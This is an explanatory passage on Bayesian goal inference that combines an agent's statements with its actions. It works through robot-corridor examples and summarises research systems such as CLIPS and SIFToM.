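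The third answer seems to describe many smokers most accurately, and it counts against the general claim about actions. Stated intentions slightly improve a forecast based on past behaviour, as the remaining correlation of 0.22 indicates. They would not if past actions already showed everything about a person's goals. Which evidence is more useful also depends on what the observer wants to know. The man's record is the better guide to whether he will smoke tonight, but a clinic deciding whether to offer him a place on a course should ask him whether he wants one, and then see whether he turns up.

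## How a spoken goal enters the inference

Inverse planning can also be applied to speech, because speaking is an action. An observer can estimate how probable a sentence would be under each goal, as it does for a step in the corridor. Observers can also use a statement in cruder ways, and the differences between these methods matter most when the statement is false.

### Three ways to use a statement

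Suppose the robot says, "I want to get to the storeroom." The simplest response is to believe it and set the probability that the storeroom is its goal to 1. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can change a probability of 1. If the statement is false and the robot walks left, the observer has to treat every step as a slip, even after the robot has parked at the dock and begun to charge.

The observer could instead let the statement change the prior, say from even odds to 9 to 1 for the storeroom. If the robot then takes three steps left, the odds become about 7 to 1 for the dock, so the observer recovers from the false statement. But the figure of 9 is arbitrary, and the observer would use it both for a robot that names the storeroom only when it is going there and for one that names the storeroom every morning wherever it is going. It is also unclear what the observer should do if the robot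 speaks after it has started walking, or repeats itself.

The better method treats the statement as evidence with its own likelihood. The observer estimates how likely the robot would be to say this if its goal were the storeroom, and how likely if its goal were the dock. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the result is the same as before, but the 9 now rests on a claim about the speaker that the observer can check and revise. If the robot names the storeroom every morning wherever it is going, both probabilities are close to 1 and the statement doesn't change the observer's estimate of the goal. After a false statement, the observer can also lower its estimate of the robot's speaker reliability, the probability that its statements track its goal.

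*Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, an introductory blog post, makes the same distinction between what a hearer learns from an utterance's literal content and what they learn from the speaker's choice to say it. Taking the robot at its word is the extreme case, which assumes that a robot bound for the dock would never say "storeroom".

### The joint rule

Write u for the utterance and a₁, …, aₙ for the robot's steps. Bayes' rule gives

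P(goal | u, a₁…aₙ) ∝ P(goal) × P(u, a₁…aₙ | goal)

The last term is the probability of everything the robot said and did. Like any joint probability, it splits into two factors:

P(u, a₁…aₙ | goal) = P(u | goal) × P(a₁…aₙ | u, goal)

So far this is only probability theory. The assumption comes next. If the observer already knew the goal, hearing the utterance would not help it to predict the steps, so u drops out of the second factor. The Boltzmann policy makes each step depend only on the goal and on the robot's current situation, so the probabilities of the steps multiply:

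P(goal | u, a₁…aₙ) ∝ P(goal) × P(u | goal) × P(a₁ | goal) × … × P(aₙ | goal)

The observer multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for the sentence and another for the steps. If the prior odds are even, and the ratios are 9 for the sentence and 64 for three steps to the right, the odds in favor of the storeroom become 9 × 64, or 576 to 1.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule for an onlooker who watches a person and a robot working as a team. The person wants one of four gems and may ask the robot for help, and the product includes the actions of both. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), the observer is the robot assistant itself, and it has to leave its own actions out of the product.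 Otherwise, an assistant that had not yet moved could treat its own inaction as evidence that the person wanted something that needed no help.

A model of speech also has to cover silence. In the 2023 model, a person speaks with probability 0.95 if their plan needs the robot's help and 0.05 if it does not. Silence is therefore 19 times as likely when the person can reach the goal alone as when they need help. The 2024 model gives the person the same chance of speaking whatever the plan, so silence carries no information about the goal.

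The remaining term, P(u | goal), comes from the utterance model, which is the observer's account of how probable each sentence is given the agent's goal and plan. To compare some utterance models, suppose the robot has three possible goals, equally likely at the start: the dock on the left, the storeroom on the right, and the workshop just beyond the storeroom. It has only three recorded sentences, "I'm going left", "I'm going right" and "I'm going to the workshop". It plays "I'm going right".

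### Sentences as sets of paths

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for learning what a person wants from many kinds of behaviour, including demonstrations, corrections, instructions and switching a robot off. They treat each as a choice from a set of options that approximately maximises the person's reward. Sentences pose a problem, because a reward function scores paths through the world and has no score for the words "Avoid the rug". Jeon and colleagues replace the sentence with the set of all paths that fit it, here every path that stays off the rug, and treat those paths as equally likely. The sentence is then worth the average reward of the paths in its set, and the Boltzmann formula does the rest:

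P(sentence | reward) = exp(β × average reward of the paths that fit it) / (sum of the same quantity over all available sentences)

In their setting, a person instructs a robot, but the formula also works for an agent that describes its own path. Suppose a path has a reward of 1 if it ends at the robot's goal and 0 otherwise, and β is about 2.2, so that exp(β) is 9.

If the robot wants the storeroom, "I'm going right" fits one path it wants and one it does not. The sentence's average reward is one half, which gives it a weight of 3. The other two sentences fit only unwanted paths and have a weight of 1 each, so the robot says "I'm going right" with probability 3/5. A robot that wants the workshop also gives "I'm going right" a weight of 3, but it gives "I'm going to the workshop" a weight of 9. It therefore says "I'm going right" with probability 3/13. A robot that wants the dock says it with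 probability 1/11. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of 0.65 for the storeroom, 0.25 for the workshop and 0.10 for the dock.

The sentence fits the storeroom and the workshop equally well, but the storeroom is the more likely goal because a robot going to the workshop could have used a better sentence. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey this instruction by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

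This model also allows for the possibility that the robot's statement is false. If the robot now takes three steps left, the probability that its goal is the dock rises from 0.10 to about 0.88.

### Sentences chosen for a listener

Rational speech act theory, a family of models from linguistics and psychology, starts from what a speaker wants a listener to believe. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the basic version in three stages.

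The calculation begins with an imaginary literal listener, who assumes that the speaker's statement is true and knows nothing else. This listener gives the storeroom and the workshop a probability of one half each after hearing "I'm going right", but gives the workshop a probability of 1 after hearing "I'm going to the workshop".

Next comes a speaker who chooses sentences by their effect on the literal listener:

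P(sentence | goal) ∝ exp(α × (log P_literal(goal | sentence) − cost of the sentence))

The parameter α plays the same role as β in planning, and the cost covers things like sentence length. A robot going to the workshop has two true sentences to choose from. The literal listener infers the correct goal with probability 1 from "I'm going to the workshop" and 1/2 from "I'm going right", so if α is 1 and the costs are zero, the robot says them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A robot going to the storeroom has only one true sentence, "I'm going right", so it always says that.

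The real observer, or pragmatic listener, applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. "I'm going right" has a probability of 1 if the goal is the storeroom and 1/3 if it is the workshop, so with equal priors the posterior is 0.75 for the storeroom and 0.25 for the workshop. If the longer sentence had an utterance cost of 0.69, a robot bound for the workshop would use the two sentences equally often, and the storeroom's probability would fall to 0.67. Without that cost, an observer who had thought the workshop four times as likely as the storeroom would still favour it by 4 to 3 after hearing "I'm going right".

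| Observer | Dock | Storeroom | Workshop | Dock after three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reward-rational choice | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

The zeros are a serious defect here. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker in the basic theory never says anything false if a true sentence is available. Scontras and colleagues show that this holds at every value of α. Lowering α only makes the speaker choose less well among true sentences, whereas lowering β makes wrong steps more common. Someone who uses the basic theory to interpret "I'm going right" can therefore never conclude that the robot was going to the dock.

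Jeon and colleagues describe their treatment of language as equivalent to rational speech act theory. Both model a speaker choosing among alternatives, but in the forms given here they treat false sentences differently. The basic rational speech act theory gives a false sentence zero probability, while in Jeon and colleagues' version a sentence with an average reward of zero still has a positive weight. The basic theory is easy to repair because, as Scontras and colleagues note, literal meaning can take values between 0 and 1. If "I'm going right" counts as 0.05 true of the dock, the dock has a probability of about 0.02 after the sentence and a little over one half after the robot takes three steps to the left. The observer then needs a basis for choosing the value 0.05.

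Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* reviews experiments in which people divided $100 in bets between possible meanings of a word. The theory's predictions closely matched their average bets. The paper presents the theory mainly as an account of what listeners assume about speakers, and allows that those assumptions may be optimistic.

### Sentences scored by a language model

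Real speakers can choose from far more than three sentences. Ying and colleagues handled this in 2023 by using GPT-3, an early large language model, as part of the utterance model. For each possible goal, their method computes the most efficient plan and keeps only the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. It then gives GPT-3 seven examples of planned steps paired with natural requests, followed by the steps it kept, and reads off the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the sentence the person actually used.

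The 2024 version adds more uncertainty about what the speaker will mention. It looks a limited number of steps ahead and assumes that the speaker picks a random handful of the important ones. The speaker can announce its own next step as well as ask for help, as in "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" Since the observer does not know which steps the speaker meant to express, it sums over the possibilities:

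P(sentence | plan) = sum over sets of steps of P(sentence | steps) × P(steps | plan)

Suppose the robot's plan for reaching the storeroom includes fetching a key and unlocking a door, and it mentions one of the two at random. The language model gives "I'm just getting the key" a probability of 0.02 if the robot means to mention the key and 0.0002 if it means to mention the door. The sentence then has a probability of 0.0101 under this plan. If its probability under the plan for the dock is 0.0001, the likelihood ratio is about 100 to 1 in favor of the storeroom, so the observer can infer the goal even though the robot named only a subgoal. Any exact sentence is improbable, but this doesn't affect the inference because only the ratio matters.

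Ying and colleagues call their utterance model heuristic because they chose by hand which steps were worth mentioning. They also call it "overly rational" because its speaker describes only the best plan, while real speakers forget steps or describe worse plans. A more thoughtful speaker would mention the steps that best distinguish its plan from others the listener might expect.

A false statement still gets a nonzero probability here, because a language model assigns some probability to any string of words. But that probability measures how often the model would write "red" after a prompt about a blue key, not how often the speaker lies.

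### Whether speech belongs in the model at all

The case for the joint rule rests on four premises:

Premise 1: Speaking is a choice among things the agent could have said.

Premise 2: The goal that guides the agent's actions also guides its choice of words.

Premise 3: The observer can judge how probable a sentence is under each goal.

Premise 4: If the observer knew the goal, the words would tell it nothing more about the actions.

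Rational speech act theory grew out of the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who wanted to see talking as "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior". But much speech seems to involve little choice. Goodman and Frank cite evidence that speakers are egocentric, make mistakes and have their own habits of phrasing. A robot may also play a recording whenever its motor starts.

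The joint rule works even with careless speakers, as long as the observer has the right probability of each utterance under each goal. A recording that plays whatever the goal is equally probable under all of them, so hearing it doesn't change the inference. A lower α can account for random carelessness in choosing among true sentences, but habits are harder to account for. For example, speakers often give more detail than they need to, and an observer who assumes they are brief will read too much into the extra detail.

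Even the decision whether to speak can be informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or tell it what to do.

A stronger objection to the premise that one goal guides both words and actions is that people often say what their listener wants to hear. Suppose the storekeeper has been waiting all morning for the robot, and a robot eager to please says either "I'm coming to the storeroom" or "I'm going to the dock". It might say the first with probability 0.9 when it is coming and 0.6 when it is really going to the dock to charge, so hearing it favors the storeroom by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It would then say the second with probability 0.1 when its goal is the storeroom and 0.4 when its goal is the dock, so this unwelcome statement is stronger evidence, favoring the dock by a ratio of 4.

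As this example suggests, the joint rule can still hold despite the objection if the observer models the speaker's other aims. Goodman and Frank describe speakers who value kindness as well as informing the listener, and so appear polite. The observer must then also estimate how much the robot cares about pleasing the storekeeper, and "I'm coming to the storeroom" fits both a robot that is coming and one that is eager to please. If a machine's speech comes from a component with no connection to its planner, the premise is false.

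The objection to scoring sentences is that nobody can list everything an agent might have said, and the list affects the answer. Suppose the robot had a fourth recording, "I'm going to the storeroom". In the basic rational speech act model, robots going to the storeroom and the workshop would then both say "I'm going right" one time in three, so the sentence would no longer help an observer tell the two destinations apart. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who guesses the wrong set of options may draw worse conclusions.

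A language model doesn't need a list, but its scores still depend on the examples in its prompt and on someone's choice of which steps matter. Rough scores are often good enough. For example, on almost any sensible list, an honest robot heading for the dock is unlikely to announce the storeroom. The scores are much less reliable for fine distinctions, such as why the robot said "right" when it could have named a room.

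### When words and actions are not independent

Jeon and colleagues state the independence premise as a condition for multiplying different kinds of evidence. The premise fails whenever words and actions share a cause other than the goal. Suppose one in ten robots whose goal is the storeroom sets off left, toward a back entrance, and the rest set off right. Every robot correctly states the direction it has chosen. The observed robot says "I'm going left" and takes three steps left.

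If the goal is the storeroom, the sentence has a probability of 0.1, and the three steps have a probability of about 0.058 once the observer allows for both routes. The joint rule multiplies these probabilities, which gives odds of about 88 to 1 for the dock. This counts the unusual route against the storeroom twice. If a robot heading for the storeroom says it is going left, the observer already knows that it is using the back entrance, and the three steps are exactly what the observer would expect. The correct odds are therefore 10 to 1.

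The remedy is to make words and actions independent given the plan, and then sum over plans:

P(goal | u, a₁…aₙ) ∝ P(goal) × sum over plans of P(plan | goal) × P(u | plan) × P(a₁…aₙ | plan)

Ying and colleagues, like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, condition speech and action on a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. This helps, but it would not fully remove the double counting in this example, because such a policy does not commit the agent to one route. The observer needs to treat the chosen route itself as an unknown.

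Promises cause a different problem because they change what the speaker does next. Suppose the robot would rather charge, but promises a colleague to fetch a box from the storeroom. If it keeps its promise, it steps right with probability 0.8, just as it would if it had wanted to visit the storeroom anyway. The observer then can't tell from its later steps which goal it preferred before it promised. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the robot ignores its promises, three steps right favour the storeroom by only about 2 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 without the promise.

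Because what a robot says may affect what it does next, the observer can condition the probability of each later action a on the utterance u, as P(a | u, goal), and leave u out for actions the robot took before it spoke. The earlier actions are then better evidence of what the robot wanted for itself, while the later ones are better evidence of whether it does what it said it would.

A request needs less special treatment because the action probabilities already depend on the current state of the world. If the robot asks someone to unlock the storeroom and the door opens, those probabilities account for any change in its best next step.

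### Language about the agent

The joint rule applies to what the agent itself says. A colleague's remark that "the robot is going to the storeroom" needs different treatment, because it comes directly from what the colleague knows. If the colleague has only watched the same three steps as the observer, the remark adds no evidence, even if it is sincere, and multiplying by a ratio for it would count the steps twice. If the colleague wrote the robot's schedule, the remark could be stronger evidence than the steps.

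*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* uses language of this second kind. Its input describes a contestant on an obstacle course, including where the trophies are, which keys open which doors and what the contestant has done. A language model translates this description into code that sets up the course and records the actions, and ordinary inverse planning then infers which trophy the contestant wants. NIPE takes the narrator's sentences as true, with no allowance for error, although the paper suggests modelling how the language arises as a future improvement.

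In one description, a silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and a bronze trophy is five steps south. She walks four steps south. People and NIPE both inferred that she wants the bronze, since she has walked past the silver. The two 2023 language models that answered directly favoured the silver. Across 18 descriptions, NIPE's answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4, the better of the two language models.

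Research on belief statements uses an agent's actions to evaluate a sentence about its beliefs, instead of using the sentence as evidence about the agent. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people a player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes, and asked them to rate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." Their model infers the player's goal and beliefs from its actions, translates the sentence into logic and calculates how likely it is to be true. The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.92, but in this experiment the player always knew where the keys were.

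In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) allowed the player to be ignorant or mistaken. They also gave belief words numerical thresholds, fitted to people's ratings. The player needs to give a statement a probability of at least 0.75 to "believe" it, 0.2 to think it "might" be true, and 0.95 to think it "must" be true. The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.76. It fell to 0.40 in a version where the player simply moved closer to its goal without planning to fetch keys, and to 0.10 in a version where the player's beliefs were always true.

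One scenario shows why both assumptions matter. When the player walks away from box 3, people think the player probably believes the box is empty. The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. People now think it much less likely that the player believes box 3 is empty, but they lower their ratings less sharply for the claim that the player believed this at the start. The player may have believed it then, or may only have thought box 2 was a better choice.

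The same method could help with an agent's statements about itself. If the robot says "I think the storeroom is on the left", an observer could compare the sentence with the beliefs that best explain the robot's steps. The observer would still need an utterance model that specifies how often the robot reports its beliefs correctly.

### A goal the observer had not listed

Suppose the robot says, "I'm going up to the roof." An observer who has considered only the dock and the storeroom cannot infer that the robot is going to the roof, because a goal that is not on the observer's list has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise it. The sentence may be about equally improbable under both listed goals, in which case it barely changes the odds between them.

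*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, introduced open-ended goal inference, which can add goals during the inference. In the paper's word-spelling task, the method proposes new words by completing the partial words in the blocks, using statistics on which letters tend to follow one another. For each new word, it computes what someone spelling that word would probably have done from the beginning and compares this with all the actions so far. It also divides the word's weight by the probability of having proposed it, so that a word gains no advantage from being more likely to be proposed.

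The proposed goals come from the robot's actions, but a sentence could supply them too. Suppose the observer gives the roof a prior probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly between the dock and the storeroom. The robot would announce the roof with probability 0.9 if it were going there and 0.001 otherwise. The announcement alone raises the probability that the roof is the goal to about 0.90. But suppose the stairs to the roof are at the left end of the corridor and the robot took three steps right before it spoke. If it were going to the roof, those steps would have a probability of only 0.008. Including them lowers the roof's probability to 0.22 and raises the storeroom's to 0.77. The observer can therefore add a named goal to its list of candidates without having to believe the robot.

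The sentence both suggests the goal and is evidence for it. Dividing by the proposal probability separates these two effects, provided the observer gives the roof the prior it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. That prior is hard to choose once the roof has been mentioned. With a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the roof's final probability would be about 0.03.

To check a new goal against the robot's steps, the observer also needs a model of how a robot would pursue that goal. The observer can add the roof to its list of possible goals because it knows where the stairs are. If the robot says it wants to be useful, the observer can add that goal too, but three steps to the right are not evidence for or against it until the observer has worked out which steps would be useful.

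## Tests with speakers who cooperate

In 2023 Ying and colleagues tested whether people combine words and actions as the joint rule predicts. The speaker in their experiment wanted help and had no reason to hide anything.

### A team in a maze

A human player and a robot work as a team in a maze. Like the earlier mazes, it has locked doors and single-use keys, but each key fits only doors of its own colour. The human wants one of four gems, which are red, yellow, blue and green. The robot can't pick up gems, but the two players can hand each other keys when they stand side by side.

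The researchers made 20 animations set in six mazes and wrote an instruction for each, such as "Pass me the blue key." The human always gave the instruction before anyone moved. Sixty people saw the animations with the instructions, and another 60 saw them without. Each person judged ten animations, which paused four or five times, the first time before any movement. At each pause, the viewer ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal. Ticking two gems counted as giving each a probability of one half. Viewers earned bonuses for accurate guesses.

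In one animation, the human can walk straight to the green gem, but a red door and a blue door shut off the robot and the other three gems. The red gem is nearer the red door, while the yellow and blue gems are nearer the blue door. The human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" This makes the green gem an unlikely goal, because the human could reach it without opening a door. The red gem is unlikely too, because a human who wanted it would probably have asked for the red door. Before either player had moved, both the viewers and the model favoured the yellow and blue gems.

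Viewers who did not get the instruction had to learn the same thing from the players' movements. They began by giving the four gems roughly equal probabilities, then lowered the probability of red as the robot went to fetch the blue key. Even when the robot had the key, they still thought green was possible. Their answers matched the other group's only when the robot unlocked the blue door.

Results across all 20 animations follow the same pattern. The table gives the average probability that people and the model assigned to the true goal. A blind guess among four gems would give 0.25.

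| | First pause | Middle pause | Last pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People without it | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction helped most before the first move, when people who had it gave the true goal a probability of 0.51 and people without it gave 0.23. We would expect a figure near 0.5 if a typical instruction narrowed the four gems to two. The gap between the groups was 0.12 at the middle pause and 0.02 at the last. The corridor example shows why the same words help less later. A sentence with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the storeroom raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 if the robot has not moved yet, but only from 0.985 to 0.998 if it has already taken three steps right.

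People who had the instruction learned little from the first half of the animation. In the blue-door example, the robot spends that time fetching the blue key, as they already expected. Only the later moves show whether the goal is the yellow gem or the blue one. The words and actions complemented each other because the human named a step in the plan but not the goal. If the human had said "I want the blue gem", the actions would have added little.

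The model's probabilities correlated with people's average answers at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. These figures cover every pause, including the late ones, where almost any sensible method gives the right answer. A version of the model without the instructions still correlated at 0.87 with the answers of people who had them, so the rise from 0.87 to 0.965 is better evidence about language than the 0.965 alone. The researchers tuned one parameter, the randomness of the players' actions, to match people's answers, although the match stayed close over a wide range of settings. They also wrote all the instructions themselves, in much the same style as the examples in the language model's prompt.

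The model treats the human and the robot as a single agent with one goal and one plan. Taken literally, this gives the human no reason to speak, since the robot already knows the plan. Ying and colleagues accept this oddity so that the observer doesn't have to model what each player believes about the other. But the assumption also prevents the model from representing a human who wants one thing and tells the robot another.

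### A robot that has to help

An observer only has to estimate how likely each goal is, but a robot working with a person has to act while it is still unsure of the goal. In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that does this, using a method they call cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS. It starts from a list of hypotheses about the person. Each one combines a goal, a value of β and, in the mazes, one of four assumptions about how much effort different jobs require from the person and the robot. These assumptions allow for people who ask the robot to do jobs they could have done more efficiently themselves.

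At every moment CLIPS searches ahead to update its estimate of what each goal would cost from the current position, then uses the joint rule to reweight its hypotheses. To choose the robot's next action, CLIPS works out an expected cost for each option and takes the lowest:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal | words and actions) × cost of the best plan for that goal that begins with the action

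In one maze, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door but doesn't say which of the two. The blue gem is the most likely goal and Door 2 is the quickest way to it, but opening Door 2 would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. Suppose the goal is the blue gem with probability two thirds and the green gem with probability one third. Suppose also that reaching the blue gem takes 10 moves through Door 2, reaching either gem takes 14 moves through Door 3, and failure counts as 100 moves. The expected number of moves is then 40 for Door 2 and 14 for Door 3, so the robot opens Door 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a robot that picks one goal at random, according to its probability, and then pursues it. That robot opened Door 2 about 66 per cent of the time.

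The tests of CLIPS used 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household, with tasks such as setting a table and gathering ingredients. In a typical maze problem, a person takes a few steps and then gives the robot a single instruction. Some instructions are ambiguous, such as a request for the red key when there are three. Others are incomplete, such as a request for one red key when the person needs two. One hundred people each judged 15 of the maze problems, ticking the gems that were likely to be the person's goal and choosing which keys the robot should fetch or which doors it should open.

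The researchers compared CLIPS with versions of itself that used only the words or only the actions. They also compared it with a literal assistant, which worked out which command the words expressed and carried it out as efficiently as possible, without considering the person's goal. A third comparison used GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images, which received the rules, the instruction and the final frame of the animation. The table shows the maze results.

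| | Probability of the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Length of plan relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |

CLIPS also matched people's average judgements closely, with correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help. The median participant's goal ratings correlated less strongly with the group average, at 0.85. In the household setting, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for inference from words alone and 0.25 for inference from actions alone.

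Some of these gaps come from how the researchers set up the comparison. In the mazes, the literal assistant stopped moving once it had carried out the command, and the person had to finish alone, which partly explains its long plans. GPT-4V often misread the picture, inventing labels for objects and missing which gems were behind which doors. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about how well it could infer goals from an accurate description. Far more capable models have since appeared.

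The actions-only version did worse because the robot stopped updating its estimate once the person gave the instruction. When the researchers let it keep watching, the share of its help that was correct rose from 0.43 to 0.88. Its maze plans were then 15 per cent longer than those of the original CLIPS, instead of 68 per cent, and its household plans were only 3 per cent longer. As in the 2023 experiment, the person's actions revealed, a little later, much of what the words had supplied.

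### Repairing misheard speech

CLIPS receives instructions as text, whereas *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot given spoken instructions that are hard to make out. A speech recogniser transcribes the instruction, and a language model translates the transcript into a task for the robot. If the task is possible and the language model gives it a high enough probability, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, a slower procedure infers the person's likely goals from their actions by inverse planning, lists the jobs the person might want to hand over, and picks the one that best fits both the actions and the transcript.

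In a demonstration, a person puts a bowl and some milk on a table and asks for the cereal. Because of background noise, the transcript reads "Can you pass the CD box?" There is no CD in sight, and the person's actions suggest they are making a bowl of cereal or possibly coffee. The language model rates "CD box" as closer in sound to "cereal box" than to "coffee", so the robot fetches the cereal.

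For a larger test, five people supplied 280 instructions for simulated household tasks. The researchers added noise, accents and mispronounced words, which gave 3,080 recordings including the originals. SIFToM identified the right task 74 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who heard the recordings and read what the speaker had been doing. Google's Gemini Pro, which received the same information as the people, reached 70 per cent. A standard speech recogniser with a language model but no context reached 64 per cent, and a method that used only the speaker's actions reached 44 per cent. In 36 videos of a person making breakfast with a real robot, SIFToM was right 83 per cent of the time and people were right every time.

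A more accurate transcript did not reliably lead to a better choice of task. SIFToM used the standard recogniser's transcripts, which had a word error rate of 39 per cent. Gemini without context had an error rate of 27 per cent but chose the right task no more often than the standard recogniser did. About 70 per cent of SIFToM's wrong choices were still useful to the team, compared with fewer than 40 per cent for every other automatic method.

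The fast route can fail when a mishearing happens to name a possible task. Suppose someone making a salad asks for a tomato and the recogniser transcribes it as "potato". If there are potatoes in the kitchen and the language model is confident enough, the robot will fetch one without checking the request against what the person is doing.

### Assistants that ask questions

CLIPS and SIFToM never ask the person clarifying questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named such questions as a future extension, and several later systems ask them.

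*Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) reused 25 of the CLIPS mazes with 55 instructions, of which eleven were impossible and six were irrelevant to the task. The assistant, built on GPT-4, checks each instruction against norms adapted from Grice's work on conversation. It fills in missing details, but asks for clarification if an instruction is impossible, irrelevant or ambiguous. If someone asks for a green key in a maze that has none, it points this out and offers the yellow and red keys. An assistant with these norms in its prompt did the tasks more accurately than one without them. Grice's norm of quality was about truthfulness, but here it covers only whether the instruction fits the maze, so a person who asked for a real key in order to mislead the robot would not break it.

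Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, let the goal be any meal that can be made from the available ingredients. Someone might say "I want a quick Italian dinner" and start boiling water. A language model proposes dishes and scores how well each one fits the person's words and actions so far. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the likely dishes and the stated preferences. Because the scores come from a language model, the method combines words and actions without the joint rule's explicit models of speech and planning.

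The robot asks a question when

−(sum over goals of P(goal) × log P(goal)) > cost of interrupting × log(number of goals)

The left side is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all goals are equally likely. The cost of interrupting jumps after each question and then falls with time. If the dock and the storeroom were equally likely, an observer following this rule would ask whenever the cost was below 1. After three steps right, the observer would ask only if the cost was below about 0.11.

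In 967 simulated cooking sessions, a robot that combined words and actions guessed the right dish 57.5 per cent of the time, barely more often than a method that used only dialogue, at 56.7 per cent. A method that used only actions scored 49.8 per cent. The combination helped more with the top three guesses, which included the right dish 98 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for dialogue and 87 for actions. The robot also took about 5 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 13 for dialogue alone, though some of that improvement probably came from planning ahead, which the dialogue method did not do. When the robot asked roughly two questions per session, the accuracy of its best guess rose to between 75 and 79 per cent, depending on the language model.

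However, reducing uncertainty is not always useful. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether a person is going to the dock or the storeroom, but the person will need a trolley either way. Asking where they are going would remove the uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues therefore compare the expected value of asking with that of acting at once in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). If the right help has a value of 10, the wrong help has a value of 0 and asking a question subtracts 1, then at even odds the expected value is 5 for acting at once and 9 for asking. But if the person can correct a mistake and doing so subtracts only 1, the expected value of acting at once rises to 9.5, so the assistant should act without asking.

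In a test on planning household tasks, this method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Language models simulated the users, who left all physical actions to the assistant, so their words were the only evidence of what they wanted. By contrast, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) infers goals from actions alone and leaves language for future work.

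### What the tests leave out

The speakers in these tests are sincere and want the assistant to succeed. In the cooking sessions, Ghose and colleagues picked each simulated person's dish from those that fitted both of that person's stated preferences, so the stated preferences were always true. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their simulated users the true intent and had them answer based on it. *AutoToM* (2025), a more general system for inferring mental states, allows for other motives by making the probability of a sentence depend on whether the speaker means to help or to hinder.

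The words also came at convenient times. In the 2023 experiment the human spoke before anyone moved, and in the CLIPS mazes the person spoke just before the robot had to help. Neither experiment included a person who stated one goal and then pursued a different one for the rest of the time.

As a result, these models can explain a disagreement between words and actions only as some kind of noise. Suppose a person asks the CLIPS robot for a blue key and then walks away from the blue door. CLIPS can lower its estimate of β, which means treating the person's movements as careless, or it can favor a goal that makes both the request and the walk slightly odd. It can't infer that the request was a pretence, because none of its hypotheses includes an insincere speaker. SIFToM can also attribute the disagreement to a mishearing, and Saad and colleagues' assistant can ask what the person meant.

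Even a sincere speaker can mislead a robot by acting inefficiently. In the only maze problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, the person had taken a poor route to their actual goal, and the robot confidently gave the wrong help. Ying and colleagues also observed informally that their 2023 model can make errors when the human stands idle for a few extra moments.

A robot's pauses can mislead an observer because waiting is more likely under some goals than others. Suppose the storeroom is locked and a porter is on the way with the key. At each moment, a robot bound for the storeroom waits with probability 0.6, and a robot bound for the dock waits with probability 0.2. The robot truthfully says that it is going to the dock, which favours the dock by 9 to 1, but then a jammed wheel holds it still for three moments. The three pauses favour the storeroom by 27 to 1, so the observer now favours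 the storeroom by 3 to 1. If the observer had allowed a one in ten chance, under either goal, that a jammed wheel would hold the robot still throughout, it would still have favoured the dock by a little over 3 to 1.

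## How the posterior changes when words and actions conflict

The robot says "I am going to the dock" and then walks right, towards the storeroom. The observer has to decide which goal is more likely and how much to trust the robot's next statement. The observer can use Bayes' rule for both, but the results depend heavily on how the observer thinks false statements come about.

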